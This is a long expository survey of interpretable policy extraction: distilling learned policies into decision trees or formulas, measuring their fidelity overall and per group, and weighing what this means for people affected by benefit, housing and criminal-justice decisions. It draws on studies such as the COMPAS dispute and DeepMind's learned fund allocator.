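Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distill networks into large decision trees and then prune them. Before pruning, the trees have up to 1,024 leaves and score about as well as the networks they copy on most of the ten control tasks. The losses that Marton and colleagues measured may therefore be largely due to using small trees. But on the two hardest tasks, a simulated runner and a simulated walker, even the large trees earn only about half of the network's reward.

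Ringer and Tokic compare three ways to prune a decision tree. The first cuts off everything below a certain depth, and the second stops wherever nearly all cases get the same action. The third counts how often each part of the tree is used, removes the least-used parts and runs the tree again. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores those parts and tries removing half as many. This third method did best on most tasks. It also records every accepted cut and its effect on the reward, so an auditor can trace how the rule was shortened.

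On a version of the lunar landing, the full tree earned 236 points on average. With 116 endings it earned 138, but with only 32 it earned 206. The results varied so much between runs that these differences may partly be due to chance.

Pruning by use is riskier for decisions about people. The least-used branch of a benefits rule may be the one for wheelchair users or for people fleeing violence. If only a few households in a thousand reach it, removing it will hardly change the average reward, and the cut will pass the check. An operator would have to protect such branches by hand or measure the effect on each group separately.

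Many decisions set an amount, such as a monthly rent subsidy. An ordinary tree gives one fixed figure at each ending, so it can only approximate amounts in steps. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines oblique questions with a formula at each ending, then merges neighbouring groups if one formula fits both. The method works inside a DAgger loop. It found two rules for a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, and they did as well as the original policy. In one group of states the force is 0.8 × position + 0.4, and in the other it is 0.6 × position − 0.5 × speed − 0.9. A subsidy rule could look similar, with rent and income in place of position and speed.

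Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks, and it did as well as or better than the other rule-making methods on nearly all of them, usually with a smaller rule. The evidence on readability is thin because six language models, not people, rated the rules. Ringer and Tokic did not ask people either, and judged readability by counting endings.

### Rules from language models

Language models can put rules into ordinary words. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a description of the current situation and proposes five rules. A small neural network, trained by trial and error, picks one of them. The language model then decides according to that rule and writes an explanation. One task is to issue a limited number of heat warnings over a summer, and a typical rule is to warn above 105°F if at least three warnings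 are left. In the other tasks, the system shares out a few wireless health monitors among patients, including mothers who have just given birth.

The system earned more reward than a standard learned policy with the same amount of training. A standard policy with fifty times as much training did better on the monitors but not on the heat warnings. In a survey of 40 people, more preferred the system's explanations than preferred those of a language model working without the rules. These tasks resemble Aldport's problem more than Pong does, but Tec and colleagues stress that the study was purely simulated.

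The method does not produce the kind of explicit rule Marta needs. The language model writes new rules for each decision, so the operator has no fixed text to publish in advance. Two similar patients could fall under different rules on the same day, because a neural network that nobody can read chooses between the rules. A patient could check whether the decision followed the chosen rule, but could not find out why the network chose that rule.

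*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) uses a language model to build lasting rules for a simulated warehouse robot, which has to replan, wait or call a human when it gets stuck. Every two seconds, the system looks for an answer in a decision tree and asks the language model if the tree has no trusted rule for the situation. An answer becomes a trusted rule once the model has confirmed it in more than one episode. If a later answer contradicts the rule, the system adds a question to the tree to separate the two situations.

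After each episode, the system replays it without the robot's intervention to see whether the intervention was needed. It retires a rule once ten of the rule's interventions have been unnecessary or harmful, provided that at most one was needed. One early rule made the robot wait for any pedestrian in its path. The replays showed that the waiting was pointless, although the rule had looked successful because the robot always got going again.

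On 20 new layouts where the robot would otherwise have got stuck, the finished tree handled 18.3 correctly on average without help from the language model. The language model it learned from handled 16.3 on its own, and rules that the researchers wrote by hand handled 18. An operator gains little by extracting a rule where experts can write one that good, but Ceder and colleagues expect real robots to meet situations that no expert has thought of.

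The replay is the hardest part to apply to people. A simulator can run the same episode with and without the wait, but Aldport can't replay Marta's year with a flat to find out whether she needed one. It would have to estimate the difference from other households.

### Rules for programmes that serve people

Economists have worked on such estimates for years. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes a line of research that first estimates, from past data, how well each person would do under each option, and then looks for the rule with the highest estimated total. A rule restricted to a short tree is called a *policy tree*. In the rent example, the method would compare 1,850 points for paying large arrears with 1,910 for paying families with a court date, and choose the second. This is the same rule VIPER produces in the example, but the method finds it without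 copying any policy's decisions.

Aldport's model could not provide these figures, because it forecasts only what happens to a household without a flat. A family with a 60% risk of homelessness might lose its housing even after being offered a flat, while an offer might keep a family with a 35% risk housed permanently. To choose a rule by its benefits, the city would have to estimate how much difference a flat makes to each household.

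*Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) extracts rules from a learned policy using patient data and a hypothetical treatment that only 70% of eligible patients can have. One model estimates how much each patient would benefit, and simpler models, including a decision tree and a random forest, learn to copy its estimates. Because the forest is hard to read, the researchers use a shallow tree to interpret it, but the full forest still makes the decisions. In one version, the shallow tree accounts for about 79% of the variation in the forest's predictions.

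One line of such a description covers 80 patients whose score for family history of diabetes is between 0.190 and 0.426. Their estimated benefit averages 25 percentage points, but the forest selects only some of them for treatment. A patient in this group could learn from this line that people like her tend to benefit, but not whether she would be treated or, if she wasn't, why not.

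## How closely the rule matches the policy

Fidelity is the share of cases that a rule and the deployed policy decide alike. It is easy to measure, but a rule with high fidelity may still be of little use. For example, if 10,000 people apply for a benefit and the policy refuses 8,000 of them, a rule that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 80% but doesn't show applicants why the policy refused some people and accepted others.

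A better rule scores 95%, which leaves 500 mismatches instead of 2,000. They might fall like this:

| | Rule would grant | Rule would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Policy grants | 1,800 | 200 |
| Policy refuses | 300 | 7,700 |

The policy refuses 300 of the 2,100 applications that the rule would grant, so it refuses one in seven applicants who meet the published conditions. An applicant reading the rule needs this figure, and she can't work it out from "95%" alone.

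### What a mismatch means for the person refused

Under a replacement rule, all 300 refusals would be mistakes. If the rule is a surrogate, the operator can tell each person refused that she is an exception, even if a clerk typed in the wrong income. Someone has to check the record and run the model again to find out whether the surrogate is poor or the file contains an error.

An operator could make such mismatches useful by promising to review every refusal that contradicts its published rule. In the example, that means reviewing 300 of 8,000 refusals, or just under 4%. It could go further and promise to grant all 300, so that the rule would decide those cases.

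The 200 people whose applications the policy grants and the rule would refuse have no reason to complain. But others in the same position may read the rule, conclude that they don't qualify and never apply, so no count of past decisions includes them.

### Fidelity within a group

Suppose that 200 of the 500 mismatches fall among 500 disabled applicants. Fidelity is then 60% for this group and almost 97% for the other 9,500 people. If the policy refuses four in five disabled applicants, the same share as for everybody else, a useless rule that refused every disabled applicant would have a fidelity of 80% for this group, higher than the published rule's 60%.

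A comparison of grant rates might not reveal the problem. Suppose the policy grants 100 of the 500 applications, and the 200 mismatches consist of 100 applications the rule wrongly grants and 100 it wrongly refuses. The rule then also grants 100 applications, so both grant rates are 20%, but no applicant succeeds under both.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove a theorem that explains why this can happen. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the rule's error on each person is its decision minus the policy's. The difference between two groups' average errors equals the rule's gap in grant rates between those groups minus the policy's gap. Errors in opposite directions cancel within each average, so a rule can reproduce the policy's gap exactly and still differ from the policy on many individual decisions. To catch those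 errors, an operator has to count the mismatches in each group.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on four datasets often used in fairness research, fitted simpler models to copy them, and measured how far fidelity in the worst-served group fell below the overall figure. In the benefit example, this shortfall is 35 points. The table gives their results, in percentage points, where the original model was a neural network. The additive model sums a separate curve for each input, and LIME fits a small linear model around one person's case at a time.

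| What the network predicted | Groups | Decision tree | Additive model | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 11.5 | 13.5 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Re-offending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of these shortfalls are small. Nearly all the large ones are in the law-school data, the only dataset with more than two groups, so large shortfalls are possible but far from inevitable. An operator cannot guess whether its own shortfalls will be large. Checking only minorities would not be enough, because the worst-served group was not always the smallest.

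The remedies that Balagopalan and colleagues tried had mixed results. When training the trees, they copied cases from the smaller groups until all groups had equal weight, but this did not significantly narrow the gaps on most of the datasets. Making the original network fairer did help. On the law-school data, it cut the tree's average gap between racial groups from 7.4 points to 0.8. But they warn that when they pushed the network close to equal pass rates, it predicted that more than 99% of students would pass. As with the refuse-everybody problem, a rule that passes everybody would match such a network almost perfectly.

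A simulation of an admissions officer who relies on such explanations estimated that gaps in fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law-school applicants. This figure is only a rough guide, because the simulation's assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked whether explanations written by language models gave the right values for a person's data and the right direction and order for the factors behind a prediction. It found 19 differences in accuracy between social groups, none of them in the two most expensive models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. The smaller models made mistakes on particular data values that were more common in some groups than in others. One small model wrote that employees who had received outside job offers "have had limited external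 offers". An operator that publishes a faithful rule could therefore still give some groups worse explanations if it uses a cheap model to put the rule into words.

### Close scores and cases near the threshold

If the extracted rule estimates risk, as Aldport's model does, the city can compare the two estimates instead of the two decisions. Aldport makes offers when the estimated risk is above 40%, so the two comparisons can give very different results.

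| Household | Model | Rule | Difference | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41% | 39% | 2 points | No |
| Second | 5% | 35% | 30 points | Yes |

The rule does well on the first household and badly on the second when judged by closeness of scores, and the reverse when judged by fidelity. The first household cares only about the decision, but the second has a reason to care about the score, because the rule makes it look as if a small change in circumstances would bring an offer.

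The usual summary of closeness is *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) ÷ (variance of the model's scores).

A value of 1 means that the scores are identical. At 0, the rule does no better than giving everybody the average score.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear formulas to neural networks and found that a formula can closely match a network's predictions yet lose the network's accuracy advantage over a simple linear model. One network forecast medical insurance costs, and the formula matched its forecasts with an *R*² of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the network had an *R*² of 0.87, the formula 0.67, and an ordinary linear formula fitted directly to the records 0.78. An operator that wanted to replace this network with a linear formula would have done better to fit the formula to the records than to the network.

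Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% by income. The linear copy matched it with an *R*² of about 0.65 in that range and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Part of the drop may come from how *R*² is calculated. It divides the error by the variance within the group, so if the network's forecasts vary little among poor districts, the same size of error gives a lower *R*². Still, an average over all homes would have hidden the difference.

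An operator can also measure fidelity for just the cases near the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have scores within five points of it, and 350 of the 500 mismatches are among them. Fidelity there is 65%, compared with about 98% for everyone else. Most of the 95% then comes from cases that almost any sensible rule would get right. Correcting a small error in the file could also change the decision for applicants near the threshold, so they benefit most from an accurate rule.

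This measure misses disagreements far from the threshold. If the model puts a household at 5% but the household would get an offer under the rule, the rule has probably left out something important. The result also depends on how wide a band the operator chooses.

### Equal results from different decisions

Operators often judge a policy by its total results, such as the number of families kept off the street. Suppose two families in Aldport each have a 60% risk of homelessness, one flat is free, and it would help either family equally. The model assigns the flat to the first family, but the rule would assign it to the second. The expected results are the same, yet the rule mispredicts the model's decision for both families.

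Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often extracted decision trees won battles in the video game StarCraft II and how often they chose the same action as the original policy. In battles of three units against three, a tree extracted with DAgger won 77.2% of the time and one extracted with VIPER won 77.8%. Despite these similar win rates, the DAgger tree chose the same action as the original policy 71.7% of the time, and the VIPER tree only 66.0%.

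In battles of eight against eight, the pattern was reversed. All five copies agreed with the original policy between 76% and 80% of the time, yet one won less than 1% of its battles and another won 79%. The copy with the highest agreement won only 24%. This may be because a few decisions in a battle can matter far more than the rest.

Liu and colleagues add a penalty for disagreeing with the original policy to the reward that guides the extraction. In the smaller battles, this raised a tree's agreement with the policy to 89.3%, and the tree also won more often. In the larger battles, agreement was only about two points higher than with DAgger.

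### The power-grid study

Dmitruka and Freivalds extracted a single tree with 199 nodes that matched a neural network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. They also extracted a random forest of 100 trees from the same network. Although the forest was much larger, with about 190,000 nodes in total, it matched the preferred action in only 63.3% of states.

A larger rule does not always match the policy more closely. Dmitruka and Freivalds's small tree matched it better than their forest, probably because of how they collected the training data. The network assigns a probability to each of 219 switching actions and uses those probabilities to draw one at random. They recorded three draws for each state, so the same state could appear with different actions. The small tree used the most common action, while the forest seems to have blended the inconsistent ones.

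The 78.3% comes from a test that used only states in which at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit, so it doesn't show how well the tree matches the network when the grid is calm. The network's choices were also very concentrated. One ending of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses the same switching action, so a rule that always chose that action might have scored fairly well too, much like the rule that refuses everybody. But many of the tree's mismatches were mild, since its choice was among the network's top three in 99.9% of states, compared with 93.8% for the forest. A second-best action may be good enough for a grid operator, but it doesn't help somebody waiting for a yes or a no.

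Dmitruka and Freivalds then let each policy run the simulated grid for 100 episodes of up to three weeks.

| Policy | Matches network's first choice | Average reward | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |
| Taking no action | – | 1,821 | 3 |

Both copies did better than the original and equally well as each other, despite the 15-point difference in fidelity. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes drew a poor action at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. They caution against generalising, because a better-trained network might have outperformed the copies. In one episode, the tree let a line briefly exceed 120% of its limit.

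The tree looks good as a replacement rule, and its mismatches may be improvements, but it would be a poor surrogate for explaining the network's decisions. Its action would differ from the network's preferred action in more than a fifth of the stressed states, and it would probably give the wrong reasons in others. When Dmitruka and Freivalds tested which inputs each policy depended on, they found that the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on which parts of the grid were connected. An engineer who read the tree to find out why the network had acted would therefore be misled.

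### The dispute over COMPAS

A wrong explanation of a policy's decisions matters most when someone uses it to accuse an operator of discrimination. The best-known example is ProPublica's model of COMPAS, which Rudin thinks misled people in this way.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 of those defendants. A logistic regression is a formula that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, here the probability that COMPAS gave a defendant a medium or high score instead of a low one. The facts were race, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, whether the person re-offended within two years, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45).

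For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not re-offend, the weighted sum is −1.526, which corresponds to a probability of 17.9%. For a Black man with the same record, the formula adds 0.477 to the sum, which raises the probability to 25.9%. That is 45% higher, which matches ProPublica's report that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. But the increase depends on the defendant. For men under 25 with the same record, the formula gives 44.6% if they are white and 56.4% if they are Black, which is 27% higher. ProPublica wrote in its main article that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

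Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, dispute this. They plotted COMPAS scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. According to the company's documentation, the score should fall by the same amount for every year of age, so these lowest scores should form a straight line. Instead they formed a curve, falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 up to 50, and 0.021 after that.

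The shape matters because Black defendants in these data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. Suppose a score depended only on age and was higher for younger people, and the Black defendants in the band from 25 to 45 were mostly in their late twenties while the white defendants were mostly in their late thirties. The Black defendants would have higher scores. A regression that uses only the age band in place of exact age cannot attribute this difference to age, so it attributes at least some of it to race.

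Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from each COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race improved the predictions only slightly. With the most accurate of their four methods, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

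Their critique has weak points too. They say ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, but their own replication of ProPublica's regression uses the same three age bands. Bands also hide differences in age, so the objection still holds, but it is less damaging than they suggest. Their age curve is itself a surrogate for part of a secret formula, and they admit nobody outside the company can verify it. They also lacked the answers to the questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the score, and they expect some of those answers to correlate strongly with race. A score that uses such answers could disadvantage Black defendants without using race.

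ProPublica also compared scores with outcomes. This evidence does not depend on the regression, and it holds whatever the COMPAS formula is. Among defendants who did not re-offend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was equally fair to both groups. ProPublica's *July 2016 Archive* (2016) records that the journalists re-examined the data after this criticism and stood by their conclusions.

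Rudin and colleagues answer that a rule which predicts re-arrest for everyone aged 24 or under also wrongly flags Black defendants more often, by about ten percentage points. So a gap of this kind does not prove that a score uses race, though it may still be a good reason to object to the score. The gap for COMPAS was about twice as large.

The two sides could not settle what COMPAS does because neither could see the formula. Outsiders and the company even disagreed about how many inputs it has. Rudin and colleagues write that COMPAS uses 137 variables, but the *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant (formerly Northpointe) says that the great majority of those questionnaire items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. A defendant contesting a score on the ground of race would have had to choose between two surrogates without being able to find out which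 matched COMPAS more closely.

### When the policy changes after the rule is published

Even an accurate surrogate describes the policy only as it was when the rule was fitted. Liu and colleagues point out that extraction methods assume a fixed policy and a fixed task. The first assumption fails if the policy keeps learning, or if an operator retrains its model every year on new records.

Suppose the benefit office publishes its rule with a fidelity of 95%, then installs a new model that decides differently for 800 of the same 10,000 applicants. If the rule matched the old model in all 800 cases, it now disagrees with the new model in those cases as well as the original 500, and fidelity falls to 87%. If the 800 include all of the original 500, the rule now matches the new model in those 500 cases and disagrees only in the other 300, so fidelity rises to 97%. The office therefore can't calculate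 the new fidelity from the number of changed decisions alone. It has to measure fidelity again, both overall and for each group, because the changes may fall mostly on one group.

The deployed policy can also change while the model stays the same. If fewer flats come free and Aldport raises its threshold from 40% to 45%, every household between the two figures will wait instead of getting an offer. A tree fitted under the old threshold would still show offers for many of them. A rule can also match less well when different people apply, even if the city changes nothing. Eshbaugh's linear copy fitted the network far worse for the poorest homes, which were outside the range of its training data. If a recession brought Aldport many applicants unlike those in its old records, a rule that had matched the model well for years might suddenly match it badly.

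A refused person's challenge can depend on the date of the rule. If Aldport retrained its model in February and Marta gets her letter in March, last autumn's leaflet describes a policy that wasn't used in her case. She can't tell this unless the city prints on the leaflet which version of the model it describes, and on her letter which version was used. The city could fit and publish a new tree after every update, but then families who had planned around the old one would have to plan again. Because the model changes, outsiders who test the leaflet by sampling decisions would also need recent ones.

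A replacement rule cannot go out of date as a description, but it can become a worse rule as circumstances change. If rents rise and families start losing their homes without a court order, they will still be told to wait unless the council amends the four-line tree.

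## An experiment in sharing money: a learned allocator and the rule made from it

Nearly all the extracted rules described so far controlled games or machines. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made one that decided how much money real people received. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), they trained a neural network to share out a common fund, studied what it did, and wrote a one-line formula that worked in a similar way. They then had groups of people play for money under either the network or the formula.

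### The game

Four strangers play online without knowing how many rounds there will be. They share a pool that starts at 200 units, which they see as flowers in a field. Each round, a "manager" offers some of the pool to each player, who returns as much as she likes and keeps the rest towards a cash bonus. Returned flowers grow by 40% before they go back into the field. If *R* is the pool now, the next pool is

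min(200, *R* − total offered + 1.4 × total returned).

The pool can never exceed 200, and it cannot recover once it is empty.

Suppose the manager splits a full pool equally, so that each player gets 50 flowers. If everyone returns about 36 and keeps about 14, the returns grow back to 200 and the game can continue indefinitely. But a player earns more in that round by keeping all 50. The preprint by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, shows a sample screen from such a round, in which one player returns 28 flowers, another returns 14, and the other two return nothing. The 42 returned flowers grow to 58.8, so the pool shrinks by about 70% in one round.

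The researchers first tried simple managers that follow a formula. After an equal first round, the offer to each player is

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (her last return ÷ everyone's last returns).

The weight *w* is the part of the pool that the manager divides equally. It divides the rest in proportion to what players returned. After the round on the sample screen, the offers would be:

| Returned last round | Equal (*w* = 1) | Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | Proportional (*w* = 0) |
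|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14.70 | 26.95 | 39.20 |
| 14 | 14.70 | 17.15 | 19.60 |
| 0 (two players) | 14.70 | 7.35 | 0 |

Equal sharing gives players no reason to return anything. Proportional sharing gives them a reason, but a player who returns nothing once gets no more flowers, so she has none to return and is permanently excluded.

### Training the allocator

A network that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues built virtual players by training neural networks on 537 recorded games between people. These networks predict how much a person would return, given the offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool. The researchers then trained another network, the learned allocator, to manage games between the virtual players and maximise the total that the four players kept. The allocator takes in the pool and each player's last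 offer and last return, and it has a memory of earlier rounds. It can leave part of the pool unshared.

In Experiment 1, 640 people played 40-round games in groups of four, with 40 groups under each manager. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the players' total earnings were. It is 0 if all four earned the same and 0.75 if one earned everything.

| Manager | Games that lasted to round 40 | Gini coefficient |
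|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned allocator | 65% | just over 0.2 |

Players earned about 150% more under the allocator than under proportional sharing, the best of the simple managers. Inequality was even lower under equal and mixed sharing, but mainly because the pool usually collapsed and nobody earned much.

None of the proportional games that lasted still had all four players at the end. For the allocator, Koster and colleagues write that 55% "of these" did, which would be 14.3 of its 26 lasting games. The figure may refer to all 40 games instead, since 22 of 40 is exactly 55%. Under mixed sharing, 30% of all games ended with everyone still playing. The allocator did far better than that if the 55% refers to all games, but only slightly better, at about 36% of all games, if it refers to the lasting ones.

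### From the allocator to a formula

Koster and colleagues found that the allocator shared more equally when the pool was fuller. To check that the pool size was the cause, they gave the allocator false readings of it in games with virtual players. When the reading was a tenth of the real size, the allocator behaved much like the proportional manager, and when the reading was too high, it shared more equally. It also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

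They built the first of these findings into the old formula by letting *w* depend on the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)^*k*.

A small *k* makes the manager share almost equally at any pool size, while a large *k* makes it share in proportion to returns until the pool is nearly full. The researchers tried about a hundred values of *k* on the virtual players and chose 22 because it gave the highest total earnings.

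| Pool | *w* | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who made half of all returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 74.9 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Players can return only whole flowers, so somebody who receives 0.07 of a flower has to keep it and is still out of the game. The exponent is high because a lower one would let players back in while the pool was small, when their offers would be too small for them to take a real part. With *k* at 22, a player who returned nothing gets her first whole flower when the pool reaches about 169.

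How long she waits depends on how much the other players return. After the round on the sample screen, the two players who returned something would share the 58.8 flowers. If they returned everything from then on, the field would be full again after four rounds. If they returned 80%, the other two would wait ten rounds for an offer of even one flower.

While *w* is close to zero, the formula simplifies in a way the paper does not mention, and each player's offer is her own last return plus 40%. This follows because the manager always hands out the whole pool, so the next pool consists entirely of returned flowers plus 40%, up to the limit of 200. In the table of offers after the sample round, a return of 28 becomes an offer of 39.20, and 14 becomes 19.60. A leaflet could state the rule in two sentences: "Your offer is what you returned last time plus 40%. When the field is nearly full, we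 share more equally, and when it is full everyone gets 50."

### How people did under the formula

In Experiment 2, 40 groups played under each of three managers: proportional sharing, the formula and the allocator. For Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues trained new virtual players on 990 games, including some played under the formula and the first allocator, and used these players to train a second allocator. They then compared the second allocator with the formula, using 80 groups for each.

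| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings | No significant difference between formula and allocator | Higher under the retrained allocator |
| Inequality | Lower under the formula | Lower under the formula |
| Players' ratings | Higher for the formula | Higher for the formula |

In Experiment 2, both the formula and the allocator produced higher earnings than proportional sharing, and both kept more players in the game.

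The paper's statistical tests suggest that if one game were picked at random from each manager in Experiment 3, the allocator's game would have higher total earnings about 61% of the time, and the formula's would have more equal earnings about 76% of the time. The formula therefore reduced earnings modestly and had a larger effect on equality. Experiment 2 had half as many groups and probably would not have detected an earnings gap of this size, so the formula may also have produced slightly lower earnings than the first allocator.

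Experiment 4 tested whether the results hold up as people gain experience. Groups played three games in a row, either under the retrained allocator or under proportional sharing. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the allocator. They fell under proportional sharing, even though its instructions gave the exact share that all players could keep without shrinking the field. Koster and colleagues did not include the formula in this experiment, so nobody knows whether earnings under it would also have risen with practice.

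These results support using the formula as a replacement rule, at least in this game. The players were online volunteers from Britain and the United States who played for small sums. The pool also grows when people give something back, as a fishery recovers when boats catch less or a loan fund does when borrowers repay. Aldport's stock of flats does not depend on what Marta returns, so the formula's success in the game is little evidence of how it would work for a housing list.

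### Whether the formula describes the allocator

The study is much weaker evidence that the formula would work as a surrogate. Koster and colleagues describe it as an approximation of the allocator's policy, but they chose *k* for the earnings it produced and didn't measure how far its offers differed from the allocator's. As the StarCraft and power-grid results show, two policies can do equally well overall while deciding individual cases differently. The researchers could have measured the match by giving both managers the same pool and history of play, then comparing how many flowers each offered to each player.

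Some differences follow directly from how the two managers work. The formula always shares out the whole pool, while the allocator can hold some back. The formula uses only the last round's returns, but the allocator also uses earlier ones, so it may treat two players differently when they returned the same amount in the last round.

According to the preprint's supplement, the learned allocators sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount. The formula cannot do this, because anyone who returns a sizeable amount gets a sizeable offer back. If the operator published the formula as a surrogate for a learned allocator, a player who had returned 30 flowers and was offered none would wrongly conclude that the manager had made a mistake.

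It is also unclear how much the allocator contributed to the formula. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep mechanism design* that designers who write policies by hand are limited by their imagination, whereas neural networks can explore an almost unlimited range of policies, though the results are often less interpretable and transparent. In this experiment, the idea of tying equality to the size of the pool came from the allocator. But a designer who had thought of it independently could have found the same formula by searching for *k* with only the virtual players, without training an allocator.

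Players could also dispute the choice of 22 for *k*. With *k* at 5, a player who returned nothing would get 8.9 flowers from a pool of 150, compared with 0.07 with *k* at 22. The justification for 22 is that virtual players earned the most in total with it, so a player could object that the virtual players are unlike real ones or that total earnings are the wrong goal. In simulations, Koster and colleagues trained allocators to also reduce inequality, and the more weight they gave to this aim, the less the players earned in total. Somebody therefore has to decide how much total earnings to give up for less inequality.

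### Why players preferred the formula

After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated their manager on a five-point scale. Those who had played under the formula rated it higher for fairness, being easy to understand and encouraging people to contribute, and they were more eager to play with the same manager again. Each group had played under only one manager, so no player compared the two directly.

The two sets of players had also read different instructions. Those under the formula were told that the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when there were many in the field, and would favour the players who had returned the most when there were few. Those under the allocator were told only that the manager aimed for all players to make as much money as possible, a message Koster and colleagues call "intentionally less informative". The fuller instructions probably made the formula-based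 manager easier to understand, and the difference in wording may have affected the other ratings too.

The ratings compare a manager that was explained to the players with one that was barely explained. This is partly fair, because a learned policy is harder to describe and any operator that used one would have the same difficulty. But the researchers knew more than they told the players. They could have said that the allocator shares more equally when the field is full and that it usually cuts people off for only a few rounds.

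Players may also have preferred the formula because earnings were more equal under it and nobody who had just returned a lot was suddenly cut off. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed two more sets of groups, one playing under the formula but told only its goal, and one playing under the allocator with the best description available.

The wording probably had less effect on how much people returned. The virtual players were trained on games in which nobody received an explanation of the manager's strategy, yet they predicted the results of Experiment 2 well. If the explanations had greatly changed people's behaviour, those predictions should have been worse.

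Players under the formula did not see the actual rule either. Their instructions did not specify how full the field had to be before the manager shared equally, and most people would probably think that 160 flowers out of 200 is a lot. At that level, a player who has returned nothing gets 0.3 of a flower. The equal part of the formula outweighs the proportional part only above about 194 flowers. A player who was left out at 160 could reasonably complain that the manager had not followed the instructions, which were too vague to show whether she was right.

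At the end of every round, the screen shows the size of the field and what each player received and returned. If players also had the exact formula, they could use a calculator to work out what their next offers should be. The experiment came close to giving people a rule they could check, but it didn't test whether they would check it, and they had nobody to complain to.

### A learned planner for networks

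A later study did fit its rules to the learned policy's own decisions. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated a network of 50 people with an average of four links each. Each person has a pool shared with the people they are linked to. Those who cooperate pay from their savings into their own pool and their neighbours' pools. The pools grow, and a planner divides each one among its members. People tend to copy neighbours who are earning more, and anyone whose savings fall too low cannot contribute.

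Equal sharing again led to collapse. Under proportional sharing, only about half the people cooperated and the Gini coefficient was about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected members, a learned planner brought cooperation close to 100% within 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Early in training, Oin and colleagues had this planner imitate equal sharing, proportional sharing and a version of Koster's formula adapted to the network. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when the planner imitated all three, but none of eight succeeded without the formula.

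They then described each of the planner's decisions as a mixture of three simple ones: divide the pool equally, divide it in proportion to contributions, or give it to the person at its centre. In their first rule, the mixture depends only on the average savings of the pool's members. In the second, it also depends on how many links the person at the centre has.

| | Savings only | Savings and links |
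|---|---|---|
| Lines in the table of weights | 14 | 46 |
| Planner's decisions used to fit it | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Average error in a person's share of a pool | 0.7 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |

The first rule's error in describing the planner is small on average but largest for the poorest pools, where it reaches 7 percentage points, ten times the average. Five people share each of these pools, so an equal share is 20% and an error of 7 points is serious.

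The planner also shared these poorest pools the most equally. It divided about 40% of such a pool equally, so somebody who had contributed nothing still got about 8% of it. In the next band of savings, a non-contributor got less than 1%. Koster's formula does the reverse and is least generous to non-contributors when the pool is low. This may be because people in the network game, unlike in Koster's, contribute out of their savings, so the planner can keep a poor person able to cooperate by giving them a little. It would therefore be unwise to treat "share equally in good times" as a general principle for dividing common resources.

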